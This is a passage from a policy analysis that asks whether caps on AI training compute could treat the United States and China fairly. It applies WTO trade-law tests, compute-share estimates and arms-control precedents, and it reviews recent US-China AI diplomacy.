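China would want the limit itself to be fair even if it received chips in return. In the 2024 Resolution, the General Assembly asked for a "non-discriminatory" business environment without defining the term. People read the three texts differently partly because they can mean different things by treating countries equally.

### Equal rules, equal effects and an equal say

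Equality of rule means that the wording treats all countries alike. For example, "nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP" names no country and applies to them all. Equality of effect concerns what each country loses, which can differ greatly under the same rule. Equality of say concerns who wrote the rule and who can change it.

China asks for something like all three in the 2023 Initiative, in which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" and for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. "Equal opportunities" comes closest to equality of effect, although it might require only that no government obstruct another. The ministry does not say which demand should take priority when a rule cannot meet them all.

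Rules often treat countries equally or have their agreement, but not both. The European Union set the compute threshold in its AI Act without giving China a vote, though it applies the threshold to European and Chinese developers alike. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours five states, but nearly every other state chose to join.

Requiring equal effects would be too strict, because a safety rule most restricts whoever does most of the dangerous activity, as a speed limit restricts the owner of a sports car more than a cyclist. If that counted as discrimination, hardly any safety rule would pass. But ignoring effects would let governments discriminate through their choice of criteria. In 1904 Germany agreed to a lower duty on brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level, with a month's grazing each year at 800 metres or more. The tariff favoured Swiss cattle without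 naming Switzerland. Whoever sets a compute limit could likewise choose a threshold that singles out a country without naming it.

### What trade law would ask of a compute rule

Trade lawyers have spent decades on the question of when a trade restriction is discriminatory. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lists the aims for which a state may depart from its ordinary trade duties, including the protection of human life and health. The article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, limits how the state may do so. According to the text reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law's *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions* (2017), a state may not use such a measure as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or as a disguised restriction on trade.

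A tribunal first asks whether the measure serves a listed aim and meets the condition attached to that aim, and only then turns to the chapeau. The state that introduced the measure normally has to prove its case, according to METI, Japan's trade ministry. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, counts twelve cases in which a state's defence failed at the chapeau, and another seventeen in which it failed because the measure was not "necessary" for its aim or did not "relate to" it.

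Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have never fully explained what the chapeau requires. Bartels, in *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS* (2015), reconstructs it as a series of tests:

1. Does the measure hit products from some countries disproportionately hard, compared with competing products from others?
2. If so, do the same conditions prevail in those countries? Only conditions relevant to the aim of the measure count.
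3. If they do, is there some other justification for the difference, independent of that aim?
4. Is the stated aim a cover for an illegitimate one, such as protecting domestic industry?

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP because nobody could show that the resulting models would stay under human control. American companies would lose the most, so the answer to the first question is yes. But countries whose developers can carry out such a run differ from those whose developers cannot, and that difference is directly relevant to the ban's purpose, so the heavier American burden would not count as discrimination. A limit that applied only to companies with a Chinese parent would be harder to defend. The parent's nationality has no obvious bearing on whether a model escapes control, so the rule would need a separate justification.

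The ban would also have to be necessary. If testing partly trained models reduced the danger just as well, a tribunal would ask why the treaty did not use tests, which are less restrictive. The answer would depend on how much people trusted the tests.

Several WTO disputes closely resemble ones that could arise over compute limits. In 2007 Brazil lost a case over its ban on imported retreaded tyres, which collect water and breed mosquitoes. The health aim was sound, but Brazil had exempted its partners in the trade bloc Mercosur, whose tyres posed the same risk. A compute limit that exempted military allies would have the same flaw. In 2005 the United States lost on similar grounds after it banned online gambling from Antigua and Barbuda while permitting some remote betting on horse races at home. A government that limited private laboratories everywhere but exempted its own national programme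 would be in much the same position.

By the reasoning of a 1996 WTO ruling on petrol, a state could not justify a lower compute limit for China by saying that Chinese data centres were hard to inspect unless it had first tried to agree on inspections. The United States had let its own refiners meet clean-air standards based on their individual past records but held Venezuelan refiners to a fixed standard, saying that it could not easily check foreign records. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this excuse, partly because the United States had not tried hard enough to arrange cooperation with the foreign governments and refiners.

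The American ban on shrimp from boats that drowned sea turtles shows that a rule worded equally for everyone can still be unfair. In 1998 the Appellate Body faulted the United States for demanding essentially the same turtle programme from every exporter, whatever the local conditions. It also objected that the United States had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas without making a comparable effort with the Asian countries that brought the case. The United States then opened talks with the Asian governments and accepted other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 it won. The Appellate Body therefore gave some weight to whether countries had an equal say. It expected a serious attempt to negotiate with everybody affected, but did not require their consent.

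Article XX allows restrictions that conserve scarce natural resources only if the state also restricts production or consumption at home. China lost a case under this rule in 2014. It failed to justify its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, partly because it had not restricted domestic users in an even-handed way. A Chinese negotiator could make the same argument against the United States, which restricts foreign buyers of advanced chips but sets no limit for American ones.

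A tribunal is unlikely to apply Article XX to chips. The article concerns trade, and a domestic limit on training compute does not directly restrict trade. The United States also defends its chip controls under a separate exception for national security. When China complained to the WTO about the controls in December 2022, the United States answered that a WTO tribunal could not review national security issues. Article XX is still useful as a list of questions, because both governments have accepted it for other goods.

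### How the burden would fall

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which draws on customs records, found a wider gap, with 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

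These shares depend on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. That would be 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), if the two figures refer to roughly the same date. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because so little is public.

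The table uses the shares of 72% and 10%. The figures are percentages of today's world stock of AI compute.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (today) | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Every country stops adding chips | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Every country gives up half | 36 | 5 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Every country gives up 10 points, or all it has | 62 | 0 | none |
| Same ceiling for every country, at China's level | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
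| Same ceiling per inhabitant, at China's level | 2.4 | 10 | 1 to 4 |

Each of these limits treats countries equally in some way. A freeze and a halving each change every country's stock by the same proportion, so the ratio between the American and Chinese stocks stays the same. An identical cut in absolute terms would eliminate China's compute. An equal national ceiling would remove 86% of the American stock and none of China's, while a ceiling per inhabitant would remove about 97% of the American stock. With the older American and Chinese shares of 75% and 15%, the ratio is 5 to 1, and an equal ceiling at China's level would remove 80% of the American stock. A demand for "equal effects" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which effect should be equal.

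The freeze does badly on the chapeau's second question, although it looks the most neutral option. A chip in Shanghai is no more dangerous than one in Texas, so preventing loss of control does not justify letting one country keep seven times as many. The real reason for the difference is that the United States acquired its chips first. Some governments might accept a separate, practical justification, which is that nobody has to scrap an expensive data centre. China probably would not, and most developing countries have even less compute to freeze.

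A temporary freeze on the leader alone, the United States, would on paper let China catch up. According to Stanford HAI, global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate while the American stock stood still, the two would be equal in about 20 months. In practice, China's stock could not grow nearly that fast without foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Whether China caught up would therefore depend as much on chip export controls as on the freeze.

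The uncertainty about China's stock would matter a great deal in negotiations. A ceiling at China's actual level would mean an American cut of 77% on ChinaTalk's estimate of that level and more than 90% on Epoch AI's estimate of ownership. Governments would also have reasons to misreport their stocks. Under a halving, a government would gain by hiding chips before the count, while China would gain by exaggerating its stock if an equal ceiling were set at its own level. Inspectors can expose exaggeration by asking to see the declared chips, but they can't ask to see chips they don't know about.

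By contrast, a ceiling on single training runs binds only developers able to reach it and does not limit how many chips anyone owns. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 chips, and the number rises in proportion to the ceiling. Universities in many countries could reach 10^24. Reaching 10^27 in the same time would take about 290,000 chips, which is 1.7% of the world's stock and about 17% of China's.

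The higher a compute ceiling is set, the larger the share of its burden that falls on the United States. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On average, each had more than all of China. Beijing could in principle support a ceiling just above what its own companies can reach, which would restrict only their American rivals. Like the German cattle tariff, such a ceiling would discriminate in practice despite its neutral wording.

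If a ceiling on training runs were set at the size of today's largest run, a Chinese or Indian company could also still build up to that size, which it could not do under a freeze on chips. The leaders would keep the models they had already trained, and they would have more chips to run models for customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. A company whose model was trained with far more compute than the treaty allows for new runs could therefore keep improving it within that limit, while a newcomer could not build its equal. Open models reduce this advantage, since anyone can download one and train it further under the same cap.

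### Existing thresholds and the tests in the three texts

Together, the three texts supply five tests for a compute limit: whether states adopted it multilaterally, whether the same rule applies to all, whether it leaves civilian AI development free, whether it is based on risk, and whether it helps developing countries. The test about civilian development is the least explicit, because it combines the equal right to develop AI in the 2023 Initiative with the 2024 Resolution, which covers only non-military AI.

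Two compute thresholds already in law do well on some of these tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to train it. The developer can try to show that the model does not carry that risk. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

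California's law of September 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and likewise ignores nationality. It reserves some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue has little to do with danger, so two equally risky models could face different duties. A defender of the revenue threshold would have to rely on the chapeau's third question and argue that sparing small companies is a good enough reason in itself. That argument seems acceptable for paperwork but would be harder to accept for a ban, because a small company with a rich backer could train a dangerous model.

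Neither threshold is multilateral, and neither prohibits anything by size alone. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would go much further on both counts. It would apply the same thresholds to every party and bar non-parties from owning or operating chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. The rule is equal in form and open to any state that accepts it.

The treaty does less well at giving states an equal say. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The other 191 UN members would have no seat unless the Council expanded. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty can adapt faster when fewer states have to approve a change, and that the United States and China matter most. The arrangement would give China as much say as it could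 want, but China would have trouble reconciling it with its own demand for a stronger voice for developing countries.

Some of the treaty's details would also be harder for some to comply with than others, such as the limit of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices) outside monitored facilities. Google would have to admit inspectors to data centres it already runs, whereas a Kenyan university with 20 chips might have no monitored facility within reach. The treaty could include funding for shared facilities in poorer countries to address this.

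Even the way operations are counted could favour some developers. Under the draft, an operation on low-precision numbers counts as a full FLOP, although it is less exact than one in the standard 16-bit format. The Chinese company DeepSeek, short of advanced chips, trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. It could complain that the rule penalises a technique that the chip controls encouraged. The reply would be that 8-bit training produces models about as capable as 16-bit training does, so counting 8-bit operations at a discount would let developers who use them train more capable models under the same limit. The treaty's aim seems to justify this difference in treatment.

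Asterisks in the table mark inferences. The other entries are based on the texts' explicit wording or on the terms of a law or proposal.

| Measure | Multilateral? | Same rule for all? | Leaves civilian development free? | Based on risk? | Helps developing countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification threshold | Not yet; the EU and California acted without other countries | Yes, in both laws | Yes* | Yes, if size is a fair guide to risk* | No, but costs them little* |
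| Testing or licence threshold | Not yet; the EU requires tests, and the draft treaty a licence | Yes, if testers apply one standard* | Mostly; a failed test can stop a model* | Yes; the Initiative asks for risk-based testing | Only with shared testers or funding* |
| Ceiling on single runs | Only in proposals | Yes, in the draft treaty | Not above the ceiling* | Partly; it bans large models before anyone tests them* | No, though few could reach a high ceiling* |
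| Ceiling on a country's chip stock | No; the AI Diffusion Rule was American | Only if every country has the same total or formula* | No, if the ceiling is low* | Weakly; many chips can serve harmless uses* | No; a freeze would hurt them most* |
| Tracking of chips | Only in proposals; the American bill is unilateral | Yes in the draft treaty; the American bill covers only chips sold abroad | Yes, apart from the loss of secrecy* | Indirectly; it makes other limits enforceable* | No; registers and inspections cost money* |

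Notification fits the texts best and would probably satisfy most readings of them if states agreed on it together. A licence comes second, and its fairness would depend on the testers, because an examiner can apply the same written standard strictly to one country and generously to another. A ceiling on single runs meets the requirement of equal wording but not that of free civilian development.

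A ceiling on each country's stock of chips is the worst form of compute limit. It could stop the data centres that the 2025 Action Plan calls for, and a country's total number of chips is a poor measure of the risk. Ten million chips used to answer customers' questions may be less dangerous than 30,000 used to train a new model, yet the ceiling would restrict the ten million. It might still be necessary if inspectors could not tell what chips were being used for, because limiting the number of chips would then be the only way to limit training.

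None of the five measures helps developing countries by itself. This matters more for ceilings than for tracking and notification, which take little from those countries. A treaty could add money for testing laboratories, or access to computing facilities for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues mention as an inducement to join. An exemption for poorer countries would have to reach all those in the same position, including those with no influence over the drafting. The EU failed a similar test under trade law when it banned seal products but exempted those from traditional indigenous hunts. Although the exemption had a respectable purpose, the EU lost the case in 2014 because, as Bartels notes, the ban still discriminated in practice against products from Canada and Norway, even those of Canada's own indigenous hunters.

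### Who would police an equal rule

Inspectors can also apply an equal rule unequally. The Appellate Body said in the shrimp case that a measure "otherwise fair and just on its face" can still break the chapeau in how a state applies it. It criticised American officials for deciding on foreign shrimp programmes without giving the applicants a proper hearing, written reasons or an appeal. Bartels argues that the word "arbitrary" doesn't cover such procedural failings, only discrimination that has no rationale. Procedure would matter in a compute treaty even if Bartels is right about the law, because a country accused of an illegal run would want to see the evidence before it lost its chips.

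Control over the hardware is a bigger problem. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Inspectors who used functions built into these chips would be relying on American engineering, and any spying through the chips would probably be one-sided.

Beijing showed how seriously it takes this when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export controls. Washington had blocked its sale in April and had just agreed to let it resume. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location verification on controlled AI chips, according to CGTN (2025). Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that the Trump administration also showed an interest in ways to monitor the use of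 American semiconductors in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia eight days later. It demanded an explanation and supporting material, citing three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In the statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking features. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature".

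Nvidia denied it the same week, when a spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*). The post appeared in English and Chinese. Reber also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips, which he called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

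The exchange does not establish whether the H20 had such functions. American experts' claims about what is possible are not evidence about a particular chip, and Nvidia had a market to protect. The regulator may also have had a motive besides security, because doubts about the H20 would help Chinese chipmakers. But Nvidia's objection applies to any remote control built into a chip, including one that a treaty required. A negotiator would therefore face resistance from both the Chinese government and the leading American manufacturer.

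A treaty could remove part of the difficulty by leaving out any mechanism for shutting chips off. To check a ceiling on training runs, inspectors need to know where chips are and what they are used for, but they do not need to be able to switch them off. A shut-off mechanism would let whoever controlled it cripple another country's economy, so location checks and usage records would be easier to accept without one. The worry about espionage would remain, since location data on Chinese military computers would interest the Pentagon whatever the treaty allowed.

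Unequal policing could also favour China. A method that worked only on American designs would miss Huawei's chips, which make up a small but growing share of the world's compute. It might also miss undeclared smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. If they could work together, 660,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. American officials would have as much reason to suspect China of holding undeclared chips as Chinese officials would have to suspect Nvidia's software.

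Visits by inspectors would be fairer than remote monitoring, because both countries could carry them out. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later. Their treaty also supports separate checks by the United States and China, including by satellite, so neither would have to trust the other's equipment. Most other parties have no comparable intelligence services and would have to trust the technical body or one of the two powers.

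If the policing were unequal, trade law suggests a limited remedy. METI explains that a state whose measure fails only the chapeau can keep the measure and only has to change how it is applied. If inspectors visited Chinese data centres twice as often as American ones for no good reason, the parties would have to change the inspection schedule, but the ceiling would stay in force.

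## Whether the wording predicts what Beijing would accept

Beijing could reject a compute limit even if it passed every test of fairness. All three readings assume that China's wording predicts its decisions. A sceptic would answer that Chinese diplomats choose their words to suit the audience and Beijing would judge a real proposal by China's interests.

### Words that cost nothing

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner presented a general version of this view in 2002. They argued that governments use moral and legal language whether or not they mean to act on it, because talking is easy and a government that avoided such language would look bad. Sincere and self-interested governments therefore sound alike, and listeners learn little from either. The realist political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution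 of power and have little independent influence on what states do.

None of them was writing about AI, but Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a related point about the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Its 86 signatories included the United States and China. Kak said that such wide endorsement, "especially from the US", showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). By the same reasoning, the adoption of the 2024 Resolution without a vote mainly shows that it required little of anyone.

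If the sceptical view is right, the clause on access to technology in China's AI texts should be firm when China writes alone or with friendly governments, softer when it wants wide support, and absent when the United States has to agree. Other texts that China wrote, hosted or joined can test this. They cannot show by themselves that the wording decides little, because a government can change its words for each audience and keep the same position.

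### The access clause in other texts

The first change came within two weeks of the 2023 Initiative, when China joined the United States and 26 other countries at Bletchley Park in England in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration contained no complaint about monopolies or coercive measures.

The World AI Conference issued the Shanghai Declaration in July 2024, three days after the General Assembly adopted the 2024 Resolution. The declaration kept a weak version of the clause. It called for avoiding "technical barriers" and for a fair distribution of AI infrastructure. In September 2024 China published a plan for AI capacity-building, mainly for developing countries. The plan offered joint laboratories, training and help with infrastructure, but it left out the Initiative's attack on monopolies and coercion, even though China had no co-authors to satisfy.

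Texts that China agrees with friendly countries are a better test. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They asked for wider access to the technology, asserted each country's right to develop its own capabilities, and placed the UN at the centre of governance. They condemned unilateral coercive measures separately, in the summit's general declaration.

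The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic grouping led by China and Russia, followed in September 2025 with a separate declaration on AI and passages on AI in its summit's main declaration. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates both. Neither contains a clause against barriers, although the sceptic would expect strong language from a group that includes Belarus, Iran and Russia, all under Western sanctions. The leaders supported a central UN role, better links between members' AI infrastructure, and investment "on a voluntary basis".

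The SCO leaders did strengthen a different claim, that all countries enjoy "the equal right to develop and use AI", which they said was in line with the 2024 Resolution. But the phrase comes from the 2023 Initiative, and the Resolution does not include the principle, either because China failed to get it in or because it did not try. If other groupings repeat the phrase, Chinese negotiators may eventually be able to present it as an established international principle.

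The 2026 Chair's Statement, which makes a request of frontier AI companies, puts the point about access positively, without blaming anyone for unfairness or instability. In Jiemian's copy, the chair asked for "fair participation in global competition by enterprises from all countries" and for stable AI supply chains. He also suggested international trade rules for AI, which might one day cover chips, and repeated the Initiative's demand for equal rights, opportunities and rules almost word for word. Xi still complained about the overstretching of national security in his speech on the day the conference opened, so the host government had not dropped the grievance.

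A week later, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for APEC, the Asia-Pacific grouping. APEC works by consensus, and its 21 members include the United States. The clause is absent from APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which does not mention barriers, equal rights or the UN. The members encouraged one another to share good practice on "accessible" AI infrastructure, commended "market-oriented and innovation-driven" policies, and supported open-source models if these had strong security assurance.

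| Text | Who had to agree | Access to technology | Role of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | China | Opposes barriers through monopolies and coercive measures | Talks on an institution |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Conference organisers | Avoid "technical barriers" | Main channel |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | China | Offers of help; no complaint | Follows up the 2024 Resolution |
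| BRICS statement on AI, July 2025 | BRICS members | Wider access; right to develop capabilities | Central |
| SCO declarations, September 2025 | SCO members | Equal right to develop and use AI | Central |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | Chinese chair | Fair participation; stable supply chains | Central |
| APEC statement, July 2026 | All members, including the US | "Accessible" infrastructure | None |

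The sceptic is right about APEC but wrong about the SCO and the capacity-building plan. China had a friendly audience at the SCO and wrote the plan without a partner, yet it left the complaint out of both. A document's purpose seems to explain the omission better than its audience does. China describes what countries will gain when it is offering cooperation, and puts its complaints about the United States in general political declarations, speeches and ministry statements.

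China has been more consistent in demanding equal rights and supporting the UN than in objecting to barriers. Both positions appear in texts from 2025 and 2026, while the attack on monopolies and coercion was strongest in 2023. A negotiator who wants to know what China would insist on should therefore look first at equality and at who decides.

China accepted an APEC text that left out both of its main themes: the access clause and the requirement that AI remain under human control, which Xi had repeated a week earlier. It may have done so because it was the host and wanted an agreed outcome. The text is weak evidence that China would give up its demand for chips, since that could set Chinese companies back years, while dropping a sentence from a conference statement has almost no practical effect.

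The same thing happened when APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen in November. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that AI regulation was expected to be one of the two themes China would push hardest as chair. In their 23-point text, the leaders addressed AI only by praising APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", such as its own AI initiative.

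### Two treaties that China first opposed

Older arms-control talks are a better test of whether China keeps to its stated principles when a treaty has consequences. In the 1960s China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower attempt to preserve their nuclear monopoly, and for years afterwards it called the treaty discriminatory. It joined in 1992, when its interests had changed but the treaty's text had not. It had a reliable arsenal by then, the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state, and it gained from preventing others from acquiring the bomb.

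The nuclear test ban talks of 1994 to 1996 are closer to the present question because China argued for access to technology. It wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to dig canals or reach natural gas, and said the treaty should not deny developing countries a useful technology. Most other governments objected that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. In June 1996 China dropped the demand in return for a clause allowing a later conference to reconsider the issue. It carried out its last test that July and signed the treaty in September, but has never ratified it.

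In both cases the wording predicted China's opening position fairly well, but its final position poorly. In the test ban negotiations, Beijing gave up the exception once it was about to finish the tests it needed. If it made a similar calculation about compute, Beijing would be more willing to accept a ceiling after its companies had trained models near that level, and least willing while they were catching up.

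Two cases are a small sample, and China has more at stake economically in AI. Peaceful nuclear explosions had little commercial value by 1996, whereas China expects AI to transform its whole economy. It would probably keep demanding access to chips for longer than it demanded the right to use nuclear explosions for excavation.

### Forums that could adopt a limit

China's texts also restrict where a limit could come from. The Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, and the Action Plan makes the UN the main channel. If Beijing means this, it would reject a limit that a group of Western governments wrote without China. A General Assembly resolution could endorse a limit but would not bind anyone, and the United States or China could veto a limit in the Security Council. That leaves a treaty, which governments would need a forum to negotiate.

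The obvious candidate is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI in which all 193 member states took part. Its task, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to "discuss international cooperation" and to share good practice and lessons learned. The Dialogue has no power to adopt a compute limit or to open negotiations on one. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

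A ceiling on compute would have fit the Geneva agenda, since one of the four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But governments went mainly for capacity-building. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. A proposal to limit compute would therefore have had to win over governments that wanted more of it.

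The UN's scientific panel gave the Dialogue a reason to consider limits. In its first report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It warned that by the time the evidence of a danger was clear, it might be too late to act. But the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel discussed compute chiefly as a measure of inequality, noting how much of it the United States and China own.

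China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and ministers signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry says 29 countries signed, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia.

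RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These functions are close to the Action Plan's proposals. Harmonised standards might eventually include a common way of measuring compute. Neither account mentions a power to make binding rules, inspect data centres or allocate chips.

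The membership is a further obstacle, because none of the founders named in the two accounts controls a critical stage of advanced chip production. The countries that do are more likely to belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that the Netherlands and Germany joined it in June 2026 and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. In July the State Department offered funding for a system to record the origin of chip shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama. These records could help enforce a compute limit, but the system is meant to speed up trade among partners.

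A limit would need both China and the main chip suppliers, but WAICO lacks the suppliers, and Pax Silica, which has many of them, lacks China. A country can belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan showed by joining them within a month. WAICO is open to all countries, and American membership would change what it could do, but the United States is unlikely to choose an organisation based in Shanghai to supervise American laboratories.

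A forum has come close to discussing thresholds at least once. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they would work on identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks become severe. China attended the meeting but did not sign the statement. It may have objected to the content, or to a process that a few Western-aligned governments led outside the UN. The ministers discussed levels of risk and did not propose a ceiling on compute, so China was not rejecting such a ceiling when it did not sign.

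### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The remaining channel is direct talks between the United States and China, which own most of the world's AI compute. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to China's account, its delegation objected at the meeting to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Beijing therefore already regarded chip controls as a proper subject for talks on AI risk.

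The U.S. and China held a new round of talks on AI guardrails before the Washington summit of September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Beijing did not publicly adopt this description of its position, and Xi had called in July for new laws on AI.

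After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The governments could later use the channel to notify each other of large training runs, but neither has proposed this.

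The two accounts differed even on vocabulary. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House may have reported a courtesy as agreement, which is a reason to be careful about relying on its account for larger matters.

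The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less in writing. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remained under human control. He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. Xinhua's account mentions neither compute nor chips, and Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that it contained no binding agreement on AI. The White House had not published its own account by the following day.

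The most specific claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads Washington's relations with China. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. By contrast, both governments published Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

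| Point | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments announced it in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September |
| The name "super intelligence" | White House account; China only respects the wording |
| Coordination on safety and human control | Xi's call, in the Chinese account of Shenzhen |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's expectation, in a speech on 10 November |
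| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November |
| Both leaders want regulation | Trump's remarks, as Fox News reported them |

The last entry is hard to reconcile with Trump's public statements. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites the Fox News report, which appeared on the day Trump told the APEC leaders he opposed regulation that would control or stifle the technology. He may have been thinking of mild domestic rules in one case and international ones in the other. His account is weak evidence of what Xi wants.

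Only the first two points are commitments that both governments have published, and neither restricts how anyone builds AI. The military understanding would go further if it exists, but it is about who makes a decision, so a country could comply with it while training models of any size.

### Washington's objections to global rules

The American position on international rules is easier to state than the Chinese one. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Trump told leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few hours before he met Xi, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful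 management. On 18 November, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

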